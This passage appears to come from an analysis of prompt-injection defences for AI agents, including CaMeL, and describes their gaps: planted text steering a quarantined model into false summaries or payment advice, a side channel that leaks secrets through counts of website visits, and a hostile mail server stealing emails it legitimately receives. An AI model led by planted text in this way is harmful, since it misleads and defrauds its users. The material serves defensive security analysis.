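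Planted text can also do harm without causing a forbidden action. It might make the quarantined model write a false summary or include advice that leads the user to make a payment. Tallam and Miller recommend scanning the agent's answers for this, but the scan would again depend on recognising an attack.

CaMeL does not block side channels. If the number of times a program contacts a website depends on a secret value, the site's owner can learn something about that value by counting the visits, even though each visit is harmless. Limiting repeated calls would reduce this leak.

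A hostile server can misuse data that it is authorised to receive, as postmark-mcp did. The plan correctly passes an email to the mail server, a sensible policy allows it, and the model has followed no planted instruction. Neither defence can stop the theft, because it happens after the server has received the email.
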